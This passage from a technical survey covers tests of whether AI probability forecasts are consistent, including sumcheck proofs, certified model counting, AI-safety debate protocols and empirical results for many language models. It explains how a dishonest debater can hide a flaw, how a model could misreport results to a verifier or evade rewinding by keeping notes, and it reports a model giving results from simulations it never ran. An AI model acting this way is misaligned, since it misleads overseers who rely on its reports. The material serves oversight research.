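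Programmers already use tests of this kind on software that draws random solutions of logical formulas. *Testing Self-Reducible Samplers* (2023) traces these tools to Barbarik, which Chakraborty and Meel introduced in 2019. *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tests samplers that output a single whole number by restricting the output to a range. The work required depends on how smooth the distribution is rather than how many values it has, and the tester ran up to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones.

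All these guarantees assume that the sampler applies the tester's conditions correctly. If a model generates events in a fixed order, the tester can condition on the first few by supplying their outcomes as text for the model to continue. Fixing event 200 and sampling the first 199 is much harder, because it requires inferring earlier outcomes from a later one. Telling a chatbot to "suppose there is a drought" doesn't provide the required access either, because the model may answer the new prompt from a distribution that has little to do with its unconditional one. A failed test could then mean only that the prompt didn't apply the condition correctly.

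### When deployment questions differ from test questions

The $3/m$ limit applies only to questions drawn in the same way as the test questions. Suppose one test question in 2,000 concerns court cases, and the model's answers to all of those are inconsistent. There is a 22% chance that 3,000 random tests will include none of them, and the tester will then report a failing share below 0.1%. That is true of the test questions, but a law firm that asks only about court cases will get inconsistent answers every time. If no question is more than $c$ times as common in use as in testing, the limit becomes $3c/m$. For the law firm $c$ is 2,000, so the limit is 200%, which doesn't rule out any failure rate.

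Even small changes in wording can cause this problem. Angell and colleagues found that rewriting a request, without any attempt to trick the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Changing what counts as a failure can also invalidate old samples. When Liu and colleagues lowered their toxicity threshold after sampling, importance-sampling methods built for the old threshold underestimated the new probability by about 60%. The best weighted-ensemble estimates were within about 2%, because their samples came from the original model and could include stories that the old threshold had excluded.

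Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different gap, where the questions in use are of the same kind as the test questions but far more numerous. They estimate how likely each test question is to produce a bad answer, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. In tests on dangerous chemical and biological instructions, 86% of their forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts assume that both sets of questions come from the same distribution. The researchers suggest that data from a trial with real users can partly correct for a difference, but can't account for later changes in what people ask.

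## Asking the model to prove its own probabilities

In the methods so far, the overseer does the searching or sampling. The overseer can instead ask the model to prove that its answers are consistent, and then only has to check the proof. This suits a model with far more computing power than the overseer, and the overseer doesn't need to trust the model.

### A witness from the model

The simplest proof is a witness, which for 300 answers is a list of at most 301 worlds with their weights. The model provides the list, and the overseer checks it with the same quick arithmetic as before. How the model found the witness doesn't matter, because a false one fails this check.

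If the model provides no witness, the overseer can't tell whether its answers are inconsistent or the search for a witness was too hard. The overseer could reject any list that comes without a witness. The model can always meet this requirement by choosing some worlds and weights first and calculating its answers from them. Those answers will be consistent, but they may be poor forecasts. For instance, if only 301 worlds have weight, almost every detailed combination of the 300 outcomes gets a probability of zero.

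A witness also doesn't show that the model's other answers come from the same distribution. For example, the three-world witness for the drought and wheat answers gives no weight to both events happening together, so an overseer who used it to predict the model's answer about both would expect 0%. If the model answers 24% instead, the three answers are still consistent, but the model needs a new witness to prove it.

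The model could give a stronger guarantee by committing to one compactly described distribution and proving that every answer is a marginal of it. All its answers would then be consistent with each other, including those to questions nobody has asked yet. But checking even one marginal can require adding up exponentially many weights.

### The sumcheck protocol

*Algebraic methods for interactive proof systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) introduced a way to check such a sum without computing it. A verifier with very little computing power exchanges messages with a prover who has a lot of it and may be lying.

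Take the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$". The prover claims that it is true in 3 of the 4 worlds, which means a probability of 75% if the worlds are equally likely. Both sides first replace the formula with a polynomial that equals 1 in the worlds where it is true and 0 where it is false:

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2.$$

Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1, and the protocol depends on them.

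1. The prover leaves the first variable open, adds up over the second, and sends the result, $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 1$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 1 + 2 = 3, as claimed.
2. The verifier draws a random number, 5, and puts it into $X + 1$. The prover now has to show that $g(5,0) + g(5,1)$ is 6.
3. The prover sends $g(5,Y) = 5 - 4Y$. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 and gets 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The verifier draws another number, 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23 from the prover's line. The verifier then computes $g(5,7) = 5 + 7 - 35 = -23$ directly from the formula and accepts.

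The verifier doesn't have to count anything because, as a16z crypto's *The Sumcheck Protocol* explains, the protocol replaces a sum over all the inputs with the polynomial's value at one random point. With 300 events, the verifier goes through 300 short rounds instead of doing $2^{300}$ additions.

Suppose the prover claims a count of 4. The values of its first line at 0 and 1 must add up to 4, so it can't send $X + 1$. Suppose it sends $2X + 1$ instead. When the verifier draws 5, this line gives 11, but the true value is 6. The prover then has to defend 11 with another false line, such as $5 + Y$. The verifier draws 7, gets 12 from that line but −23 from the formula, and rejects the claim.

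Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a false line goes undetected only if the verifier happens to draw the point where it meets the correct line. The prover must send each line before it learns the next draw, because if it knew the draw would be 5, it could send a false line that has the correct value at 5.

In practice, both sides calculate modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. This stops the numbers from growing and lets the verifier draw evenly from 0 to $p - 1$. With $p = 101$, the −23 above becomes 78, and a false count of 4 has at most a 2/101 chance, or about 2%, of surviving both rounds. For 300 events, the prime must exceed $2^{300}$ so that two different counts can't leave the same remainder. Longer formulas give curves instead of lines, which can meet at more points. But even with curves of degree 1,000, a false claim survives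 with a probability of less than $10^{-84}$.

The worlds don't have to be equally likely. If the two events are independent and have probabilities of 30% and 45%, the prover and verifier multiply $g$ by

$$(0.3x_1 + 0.7(1 - x_1))\,(0.45x_2 + 0.55(1 - x_2)),$$

and the sum becomes 0.615, the probability that at least one of them happens. A Bayesian network works in the same way, with one factor for each of its tables. A model could therefore commit to a network and prove each marginal it states.

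### Two costs

The protocol saves work only for the verifier. To write the first line, the prover has to add up values over half of all the worlds. Computing this sum is #P-hard, so no shortcut is known in general. A model that can only approximate its marginals can't prove them this way.

The method also requires explicit formulas for both the event and the distribution, because the verifier's last step puts numbers like 5 and 7 into the polynomial. Nobody has such a formula for the worlds in which "the economy is in recession" is true. A neural network's calculations are explicit, so in principle a developer could prove that a certain network outputs "70%" for a certain prompt, but that wouldn't show that the network's answers come from a single distribution.

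*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes this obstacle for AI oversight in general. Classical interactive proofs need a computation that is precisely defined mathematically, but many AI tasks depend on human judgement or on a source such as the web. Theorists model that judgement or source as an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose workings can't be inspected. An expert can say whether a contract is fair if a certain clause applies, but can't say whether it is fair if the clause's truth value is 5.

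### Counts with certificates

When a formula does exist, a program called a model counter can count its solutions. Some model counters can now also produce a certificate that another program checks, which avoids the exchange of messages.

In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting*, Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues (2025) start from a rewritten formula in which the parts of every "or" exclude each other and the parts of every "and" share no events. For example, "$x_1$ or $x_2$" becomes "$x_1$ or (not $x_1$ and $x_2$)". Probabilities then add at each "or" and multiply at each "and". With the probabilities from the last example, the result is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.615. The certificate consists of the rewritten formula and a proof that it is equivalent to the original.

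The researchers tested this on 180 competition formulas with between 250 and 2.75 million clauses. The counter solved 123 of them within 4,000 seconds, and the researchers fully verified 111 of those results. Producing and checking the proof typically took 12.5 times as long as counting, and 177 times as long in the worst case. These figures come from a fast checker written in C. They also wrote a slower checker and proved it correct in Lean, a system for checking mathematical proofs by computer.

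*count-catcher* (Fichte and Szeider, 2026) reports that the C program gave wrong counts for 7 of 91 certificates because it simplified fractions incorrectly. The slower Lean version gave the right count every time, although its correctness proof relied on two unproved lemmas until Fichte and Szeider removed that dependence.

Their tool turns a count into a theorem in Lean. It succeeded on 96 of the 180 formulas, and on 104 with more time, using certificates of up to 33.9 gigabytes. They also proved the exact number of ways to fill an 8 × 8 grid with eight symbols so that each appears once in every row and column, which is about $1.09 \times 10^{20}$. That proof took 7.9 terabytes of certificates and 90 hours of checking. The tool doesn't yet handle unequal weights, which most probabilities require, though Bryant and colleagues' tools do.

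The user also has to prove that the formula describes the grids correctly. No such proof exists for a forecasting question in ordinary language, so its translation into a formula remains an assumption, like a declared relation.

Approximate counting takes less work. The counter ApproxMC adds random parity statements to a formula, such as "an odd number of A, C and F are true", and each one rules out about half the remaining solutions. When few enough are left, it lists them and doubles their number once for each statement added. If 70 solutions remain after ten statements, the estimate is 70 × 1,024 = 71,680. ApproxMC repeats this several times and reports the median.

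Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting*, proved that the method works in general and built a checker for individual runs. The checker certified 1,018 of 1,202 results, taking on average 4.6 times as long as the counter. They also found a bug in the underlying solver and a slight bias in how the counter drew its random bits.

At the settings they used, the estimate has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the true count. For an estimated probability of 50%, that range is 28% to 90%, which is too wide for most consistency checks. Getting within 5% of the true count requires listing up to about 4,500 solutions in each round instead of 72.

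### Debate

People can judge many claims that they can't write as formulas. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using this ability in a debate, where one AI defends an answer, another attacks it, and a human decides who is right.

A debate can expose the false count of 4 without polynomials. The prover has to say how the four solutions divide, and claims that $x_1$ is true in two and false in two. The other AI, the critic, picks the two where $x_1$ is false. The prover now has to claim that $x_2$ is true in one of these and false in the other, and the critic picks the one where $x_2$ is false. The judge looks at this one world, where both events are false, and sees that "$x_1$ or $x_2$" is false. The judge could as easily answer a question such as "In this scenario, would the coalition survive?"

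A judge can settle a debate by reading very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one debater writes down every step of a calculation, and the other, the critic, points to a wrong one. The judge reads only the position of that step and a few values around it, about 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps. The result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Without it, the critic may not know where to point. In the example above, the critic had to know which half contained the error, and with 300 events that can require counting the solutions in each half.

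Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, remove this assumption for some problems. In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem takes, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the solution is. They extend the result to judges whose answers vary randomly. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check step by step. This could work for a model that got its probability from a long simulation and can show every step. The honest debater still has to compute the exact marginal, even when doing so is #P-hard.

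### Flaws that neither side can find

Debaters would usually prefer to split a claim into parts and expand only the disputed part. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called the main difficulty with this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give an argument that both sides know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake.

For example, suppose a prover claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number has a factor but not what it is. The prover divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and finding out which would mean factoring the number. If the critic guesses, the prover divides the chosen range into ten again, and so on for about 300 rounds. The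 critic's chance of choosing the range that contains the factor in every round is about 1 in $10^{300}$.

Contradictions between probabilities can be just as hard to locate. In the loop of 101 villages, a consistent forecaster can give every neighbouring pair a probability of at most 99.01%. If a model says 99.5% for each pair, its answers are inconsistent, yet each is within half a percentage point of a consistent answer, so a judge who examines them one at a time has no grounds to reject any of them. The error can be spread across all the answers, whereas the false claim about primes has a definite location.

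*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic, which would have to find the flaw, with an estimator that gives a joint probability distribution for the prover's subclaims. The prover then has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

Each round checks whether the estimator's probability for a claim is consistent with its distribution for the subclaims. Suppose the estimator gave the claim 60%, but its distribution for the subclaims implies 75%. If the prover said that 60% was too low, it gains 0.15 times the round's stake on average, and if it said that 60% was too high, it loses the same amount. This rewards the prover for finding inconsistencies in the estimator's probabilities. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round, and a human judgement settles the final round.

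The prover gains little in this game from an argument with a hidden flaw. If one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which, the estimator can give each a probability of 90% and still be certain that they aren't all true. This is the same kind of adjustment as lowering the probability for every pair of villages to 99.01%. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

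This method works only if honest arguments don't depend on tiny changes in probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the conclusion with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim "most studies show that it works" has a $\rho$ of about 4. An argument with 101 steps that must all be true has a $\rho$ of 101. The prover can lose with such an argument even when the argument is correct, because the protocol can't distinguish it from one with a hidden flaw.

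Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if an argument is stable and the prover knows the answer to every subclaim, the prover does better by being honest, but only on average over many questions. Their bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, because the estimator needs a distribution over $2^q$ worlds. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, lists making the estimator more efficient as an open problem.

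The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. The procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Training would have to find the estimator some other way. An earlier version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities instead of marginals, but this is corrected in the current version.

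### Results from 2026

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler method. The prover states which subclaims are true, and the critic solves a linear program to measure how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in them. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities given by the same program. If the conclusion is false, the chosen subclaim is false with probability at least $1/\rho$. The critic doesn't have to know where the error is, and the guarantee holds for every question, not just on average.

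Suppose an argument has three levels and each claim in it rests on a majority of 99 others, so there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If two thirds of the subclaims under each claim support it, $\rho$ is about 4 and one debate exposes a false conclusion with probability at least 1/64. About 190 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. If the prover relies on 50 supporting claims out of 99, a single error reverses the result and $\rho$ rises to 50.

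They also prove that no protocol can do much better if human judgement is a black box. For an argument with 101 steps that must all be true, a critic and judge who want to be right 95% of the time need at least 91 judgements between them, nearly one for each step. The tester in the village example can avoid this only because the relations between the answers are known, so adding them up reveals the contradiction.

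Every debate result also depends on the judge getting the last step right. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) states its main finding in its title. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an AI judge that overruled two debaters who had both correctly said that a program worked. The judge claimed that one line would corrupt a list, although the line above it prevented that. It then gave two incorrect and contradictory accounts of what the program would print.

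Debate also usually assumes that one of the two AIs is honest and that they are equally capable. Chen, Kalai and Xi need only one AI when the computation is robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers change. The verifier can then check a random sample. Suppose a model claims that a party wins at least half of a million simulated elections, and experts would say it wins only 40%. The model has to misreport at least a tenth of the elections, so 30 random checks will find a misreported one with 96% probability. If experts would say 49.9%, the model only has to misreport one election in a thousand, and the verifier needs more than 3,000 checks to reach the same probability.

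*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation such proofs need by letting the verifier save and restore the model's state. The verifier asks a question, rewinds the model and asks another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In a small test with a program that recognises handwritten digits, the verifier needed about 76 calls to that program to check a computation that used 67 million. Checking was faster than repeating the computation only when the computation used more than about seven million calls. The method fails if the model can keep notes somewhere that the rewind doesn't erase.

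## What tests of current language models have found

Most published tests of language models' probabilities use templates or exact linear programs on small sets of questions. The strongest models mostly satisfy simple relations, such as exclusive outcomes adding up to 100%. Models are less consistent when questions link several events, when they have to infer something the prompt leaves out, and when the prompt contains irrelevant details.

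### Early tests on chess and forecasting

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) started this line of work with chess, where programs already outplay every human. Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest programs, gives each position a probability of winning. In a position without pawns, for example, rotating or reflecting the board shouldn't change that probability. Leela's probabilities seriously violated such rules in about 0.01% of randomly sampled positions. An evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered and combined the positions most likely to fail, raised the rate to 0.4%. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs therefore doesn't reliably predict how many failures a targeted search will find.

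Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the probability of each of two events, such as the Democrats winning the 2024 presidential election and winning the popular vote, and of each event given the other. Bayes' rule links these four probabilities, and GPT-4's answers strongly violated it more than half the time.

Paleka and colleagues extended the forecasting tests to ten relations and scored all violations on the same scale. They treat the model's probabilities as the opening prices of a logarithmic market maker and compute the largest profit a trader can guarantee. This measure penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily than profit per dollar staked does. A model that gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation scores 0.010, while one that gives 89% and 1% scores 0.057, although both totals are ten points from 100%.

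OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks, 65% of the and-or checks and 24% of the conjunction checks on questions from forecasting sites. The conjunction check accepts a range instead of an exact total, which probably explains part of its lower failure rate.

### A hundredfold spread between models

Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest of the exact tests. They chose 100 stock-date pairs from August to December 2025. Each prompt showed the stock's previous 60 daily returns, usually without naming the company, and asked for the probability of one event. They collected 365,100 answers from 15 models and computed the guaranteed profit with a linear program.

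On the 14 questions about the next day's return, the average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The smallest repair therefore changed some answers by an average of 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 20 points for Mistral Small 3.2. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25.

Even GPT-OSS-120B's inconsistency was too large to come from rounding. The profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 for six.

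In one particularly inconsistent set of answers, a model gave these probabilities, with returns measured in standard deviations.

| Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|
| Return between −1 and 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return between 0 and 1 | 0.3833 |
| Return between −1 and 1 | 0.8167 |

Each of the three answers looks reasonable alone, but the first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third. A bettor can buy a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sell one on the wide range, where each ticket pays a third of a dollar if the return falls in its range. The payouts cancel whatever the return is, and the bettor keeps about 1.1 cents.

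GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions for 95% of the questions, so averaging the repetitions reduced the profit only slightly. The model was also inconsistent in its forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, which nobody can yet check against outcomes. The average profits there were between 0.007 and 0.008.

### Linked events and irrelevant details

Andrews and Sarkar also asked GPT-OSS-120B 14 questions about each of two stocks and 16 about combinations of their returns. Including the 16 combination questions raised the average profit by 0.0024, more than the model's average profit on a single stock.

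Some increase was to be expected, because adding questions can never lower the profit. Comparing sets of equal size gives better evidence. Those that contained a complete sum had a profit about 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days than those that didn't, though the stricter relation may just have exposed more of the model's errors.

Irrelevant details had a larger effect, in some cases increasing the profit about tenfold. The researchers added one of seven short notes from the person asking, and most of the notes made the answers significantly less consistent. The profit increased most when the note said that the asker felt optimistic or offered a gut feeling of around 70%.

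Relevant information could also make the model's probabilities less consistent. The profit rose when the prompt named the company, and rose much more when it included a news headline. It also rose sharply when the prompt told the model to count how many past returns fell in each range and adjust from there, but fell when the researchers supplied the counts themselves. This may be because the model counted or adjusted differently in each session, while the supplied counts gave every session the same starting point.

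All these experiments used one model and one kind of question. Andrews and Sarkar point out that they haven't shown that their ranking of the 15 models would stay the same with a different prompt. That matters if one sentence can change a model's profit by a factor of ten.

### A cause the model has to infer

Potash tested whether models stay consistent when the answer depends on something they have to work out. In one item, three sources report on whether a textile plant will close. The prompt gives each source's track record, explains that careful sources are right more often than careless ones, and says that 65% of all sources are careful. It doesn't say whether one of the three, the Gazette, is careful. The correct probabilities are as follows.

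| Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Is the Gazette careful? | 0.258 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careful? | 0.114 |
| Will the plant close, if the Gazette is careless? | 0.374 |
| Will the plant close? | 0.307 |

By the law of total probability, the last answer must equal 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374. A model can get all these numbers wrong and still be consistent if its answers satisfy the same equation. Potash asked each question in a separate call and measured the gap between the direct answer and the one calculated from the other answers. Other items were about machine faults and factual claims with several linked parts.

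Seven models answered the same 1,590 prompts. The gaps below are in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent part | Wording noise | Correlation of gap with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
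| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

The two most consistent models had average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. DeepSeek was almost exact on most items but consistently wrong on a few. Its persistent part is larger than its average gap because a root mean square gives extra weight to large values.

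The figures for persistent inconsistency are imprecise because they come from only 83 cases. Claude Opus 5.5's figure is 0, but its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.14, so it may be no more consistent than GPT-6.1 Sol. The data do establish some persistent inconsistency for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek, Gemini and Haiku.

Models mostly satisfied the simpler relations. The probabilities a model gave to the possible causes typically added up to within two percentage points of 100%. On the source and fault items that included every number, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055.

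The gaps were largest when claims had several linked parts and the evidence was given in words such as "usually". They averaged 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. The words weren't the main difficulty, since the two models' gaps were only 0.08 and 0.11 when they diagnosed a single fault from evidence given in words.

DeepSeek and GLM also made the same mistake on an item about battery charging. The question was what share of batteries would keep their capacity if technicians charged them slowly regardless of production line. The correct answer was 60.5%, which DeepSeek's answers about the separate production lines implied. But its answer to the direct question was 67.35%, the share among batteries that technicians had actually charged slowly, most of which came from the better line. GLM confused the same two quantities for fast charging.

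### Whether inconsistent answers are less accurate

Potash could compute the correct answer to every question, and found that direct answers tended to have larger errors when the gaps were larger. The rank correlation between the gaps and the errors was between 0.40 and 0.62 in every model.

Part of this correlation is automatic, as Potash notes. The gap between the direct and calculated answers can't be larger than the sum of their errors, so if the answers differ by 1, at least one of them is wrong by 0.5 or more. If the two errors were independent, normally distributed and of the same typical size, the gap would have a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the direct answer's error, even if we could learn nothing else about the model from its inconsistency. That is close to Haiku's 0.40. The automatic part is smaller if both answers share mistakes, because those cancel in the gap.

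A large gap is still a useful warning, since direct answers with a gap above 0.5 had errors two to five times as large as those with a gap of 0.1 or less. But the gap doesn't show which of the two answers is more accurate. When it was above 0.5, the answer calculated from the parts was closer to the truth in 64% of Gemini's cases but only 28% of Haiku's.

Andrews and Sarkar found that more consistent models also tended to be more accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. The ranking of the 15 models by consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with their ranking by Brier score. Part of this link is automatic, because correcting inconsistent answers in the right way always reduces their total squared error.

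The Brier scores covered a narrow range, from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily stock returns are hard to predict, so even excellent forecasters would score well above zero. The data were enough to distinguish 101 of the 105 pairs of models by guaranteed profit, but only 32 by Brier score. Some models may also have been exposed to text from after the forecast dates, which could have improved their accuracy scores.

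On forecasting questions, Paleka and colleagues found a weaker and more uneven correlation between Brier scores and their profit measure across the forecasters they tested.

| Relation | Forecasting-site questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| And-or | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| All ten relations | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Consistency on the conditional relation, which requires a forecaster to keep track of how two events depend on each other, was the best indicator of accuracy on the forecasting-site questions and nearly the best on the news questions. On the news questions, the forecasters that were more consistent on negation were, if anything, less accurate.

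General ability explains some of the overall link between consistency and forecast accuracy. A model's error rate on a standard university-level exam correlated almost as well with its Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was also small and excluded any that did worse than guessing. A second measure, which compares violations with the noise expected from random sampling, correlated more strongly than the profit measure, at 0.85 and 0.66 overall.

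### Repairing some relations but not others

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their program asks GPT-4o-mini a question and one or more related questions, adjusts the answers until they fit together, and returns the adjusted answer to the original question. It can also apply this procedure to its own adjusted answers, up to four times in a row.

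Repairing negation made the forecaster more consistent on negation, and repairing negation and rewording together made it more consistent on both. Neither repair reliably improved its consistency on relations that the program didn't use, or its accuracy.

The repair doesn't guarantee consistency even for the relation it targets, because the program pairs each question with its own related question. Suppose a model gives 50% to a question, 60% to a rewording of it and 70% to a rewording of the rewording. The program pairs the first question with the second and returns about 55%. When someone asks the second question, the program pairs it with the third and returns about 65%, so the two repaired answers are still about ten points apart.

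The guarantee for repair by projection covers the total error of a whole set of answers, but the program keeps only one of them, so the lack of improvement in accuracy doesn't contradict the guarantee. The gain can also be tiny if the answers were already nearly consistent.

### Negations and conjunctions

Language models still break some of the simplest consistency rules when the prompt doesn't state the probabilities. In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) described 60 everyday situations, such as a student preparing for an exam, and asked 16 models for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure. For 14 of the models, the two added up to more than 100% on average. The average totals ranged from 16.6 points too high, for GLM-4.7-flash, to 7.7 points too low, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly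 and the deviation from 100% disappeared.

Cho and Koshiyama use the term "optimism" for probabilities that add up to more than 100%, but a model can also produce such a total by overestimating whatever event the question mentions. For instance, GPT-5.4-mini gave success an average probability of about 57% and failure an average of about 56%.

Jev, a "typed-decision" model from the company TypeSafe, has a similar tendency. It answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of text. Li and colleagues gave it 160 short texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. When they asked about each label separately, Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts.

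They also asked whether each label applied and whether it did not, and measured how far the two probabilities were from adding up to 1.

| Model and method | Average distance from 1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 of 480 | 1 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated number | 0.122 | 47 of 480 | 10 of 480 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first token | 0.293 | 4 of 480 | 196 of 480 |

Jev did best on average, but its inconsistency was still about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce, and was largest when Jev was unsure. The two methods of obtaining probabilities from Qwen err in opposite directions, so at least part of the inconsistency comes from the method. Qwen ran with its reasoning mode off, so its results may not apply when it reasons.

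Models make fewer errors with conjunctions. Cho and Koshiyama tested in ten languages whether models rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the language, and Gemini Flash 3 in 0% to 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only in Japanese, in 5% of cases. Each rate comes from only ten sets of questions, so the differences between languages may be due to chance.

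The same three models did much worse when the researchers strengthened the evidence in a scenario step by step. In 26% to 47% of comparisons, their probabilities moved in the wrong direction. This is poor judgment, but not necessarily an inconsistency in de Finetti's sense, because the answers concern scenarios with different facts and no logical relation requires the probability to rise with each step.

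A good score on conjunctions can also depend on familiar wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested whether Jev judged a person more likely to have a certain occupation, or to have that occupation and belong to an activist group. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials with the original version and incorrectly in all 500 with an edited version. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this kind of puzzle famous in 1983, so a likely explanation is that Jev had learned the answer to the original without learning the rule. Newly written questions are therefore a better test than well-known ones.

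### Updating on new evidence

*From Prompts to Posteriors* began by checking three models for simple Dutch books on 30 sets of forecasting questions. When each question had its own chat, more than half the sets were inconsistent for almost every combination of model and rule. When all the questions in a set shared a chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma-4-31B. The test counts any inconsistency, however small, so the high rates for separate chats don't show that the inconsistencies were large.

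The researchers then tested how the model updates its probabilities in an invented world with eight classes of protein. The prompt gave each class a starting probability and explained how likely each experimental result was for each class. After up to six experiments, the model had to state the probability of every class.

Without reasoning, the models gave the correct class an average probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian reasoner running its own experiments did. With reasoning, they came close to the exact probabilities, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal reasoner.

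In a harder version, no formula gives the exact answer and the model has to run a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but it couldn't run code and reported results from simulations it hadn't run. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal reasoner.

These results seem to conflict with Potash's finding that longer reasoning didn't improve consistency, but the two tests made different comparisons. Potash compared models that all reasoned, whereas the protein test compared reasoning with none. In Potash's test, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 used 400 to 500 tokens of reasoning per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900 and was no more consistent. The protein test also put the rules and the evidence in one prompt, so the main difficulty was calculation. Extra reasoning in one session can't make the answer agree with judgments the model makes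 separately in another.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through repeated games and compared their stated beliefs with beliefs that probes read from their internal activity. In early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones. Both followed it less closely as the games went on. The score for internal beliefs fell below half its starting value by round 10 in simple games, and by turn 3 in more complex ones such as a version of poker.

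Dies and colleagues used probes and their three-valued logic to test whether 12 open models had consistent beliefs about pairs of factual statements. The beliefs were exactly consistent for at most 0.21% of the pairs. The changes needed to make the beliefs consistent were usually small, typically 1.5 percentage points for the locations of cities, 5.2 for medical facts and 6.2 for word definitions. These figures depend on the probe, and one alternative probe found larger inconsistencies.

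### How small the tested sets are

All these tests cover very few joint outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar compared 15 models on sets with four worlds. Their largest sets, which followed one stock for four days, had 256 worlds, as many as eight unrelated yes-or-no events produce. They tested only GPT-OSS-120B on those sets.

The other tests are smaller still. The relations that Paleka and colleagues use involve at most three basic events, which have at most eight joint outcomes. Each of Li and colleagues' texts has three possible labels, and Dies and colleagues checked their statements two at a time. Testing thousands of such sets makes an average more reliable, but it doesn't reveal contradictions that appear only across many events.

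A set of 300 unrelated events has about 2 × 10^90 joint outcomes. Asking a model once about each event and each pair of events would take 45,150 questions, so Andrews and Sarkar's 365,100 answers would have been enough to cover eight models. Adding every group of three would take another 4.5 million questions per model.

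## Making a model consistent by design or by training

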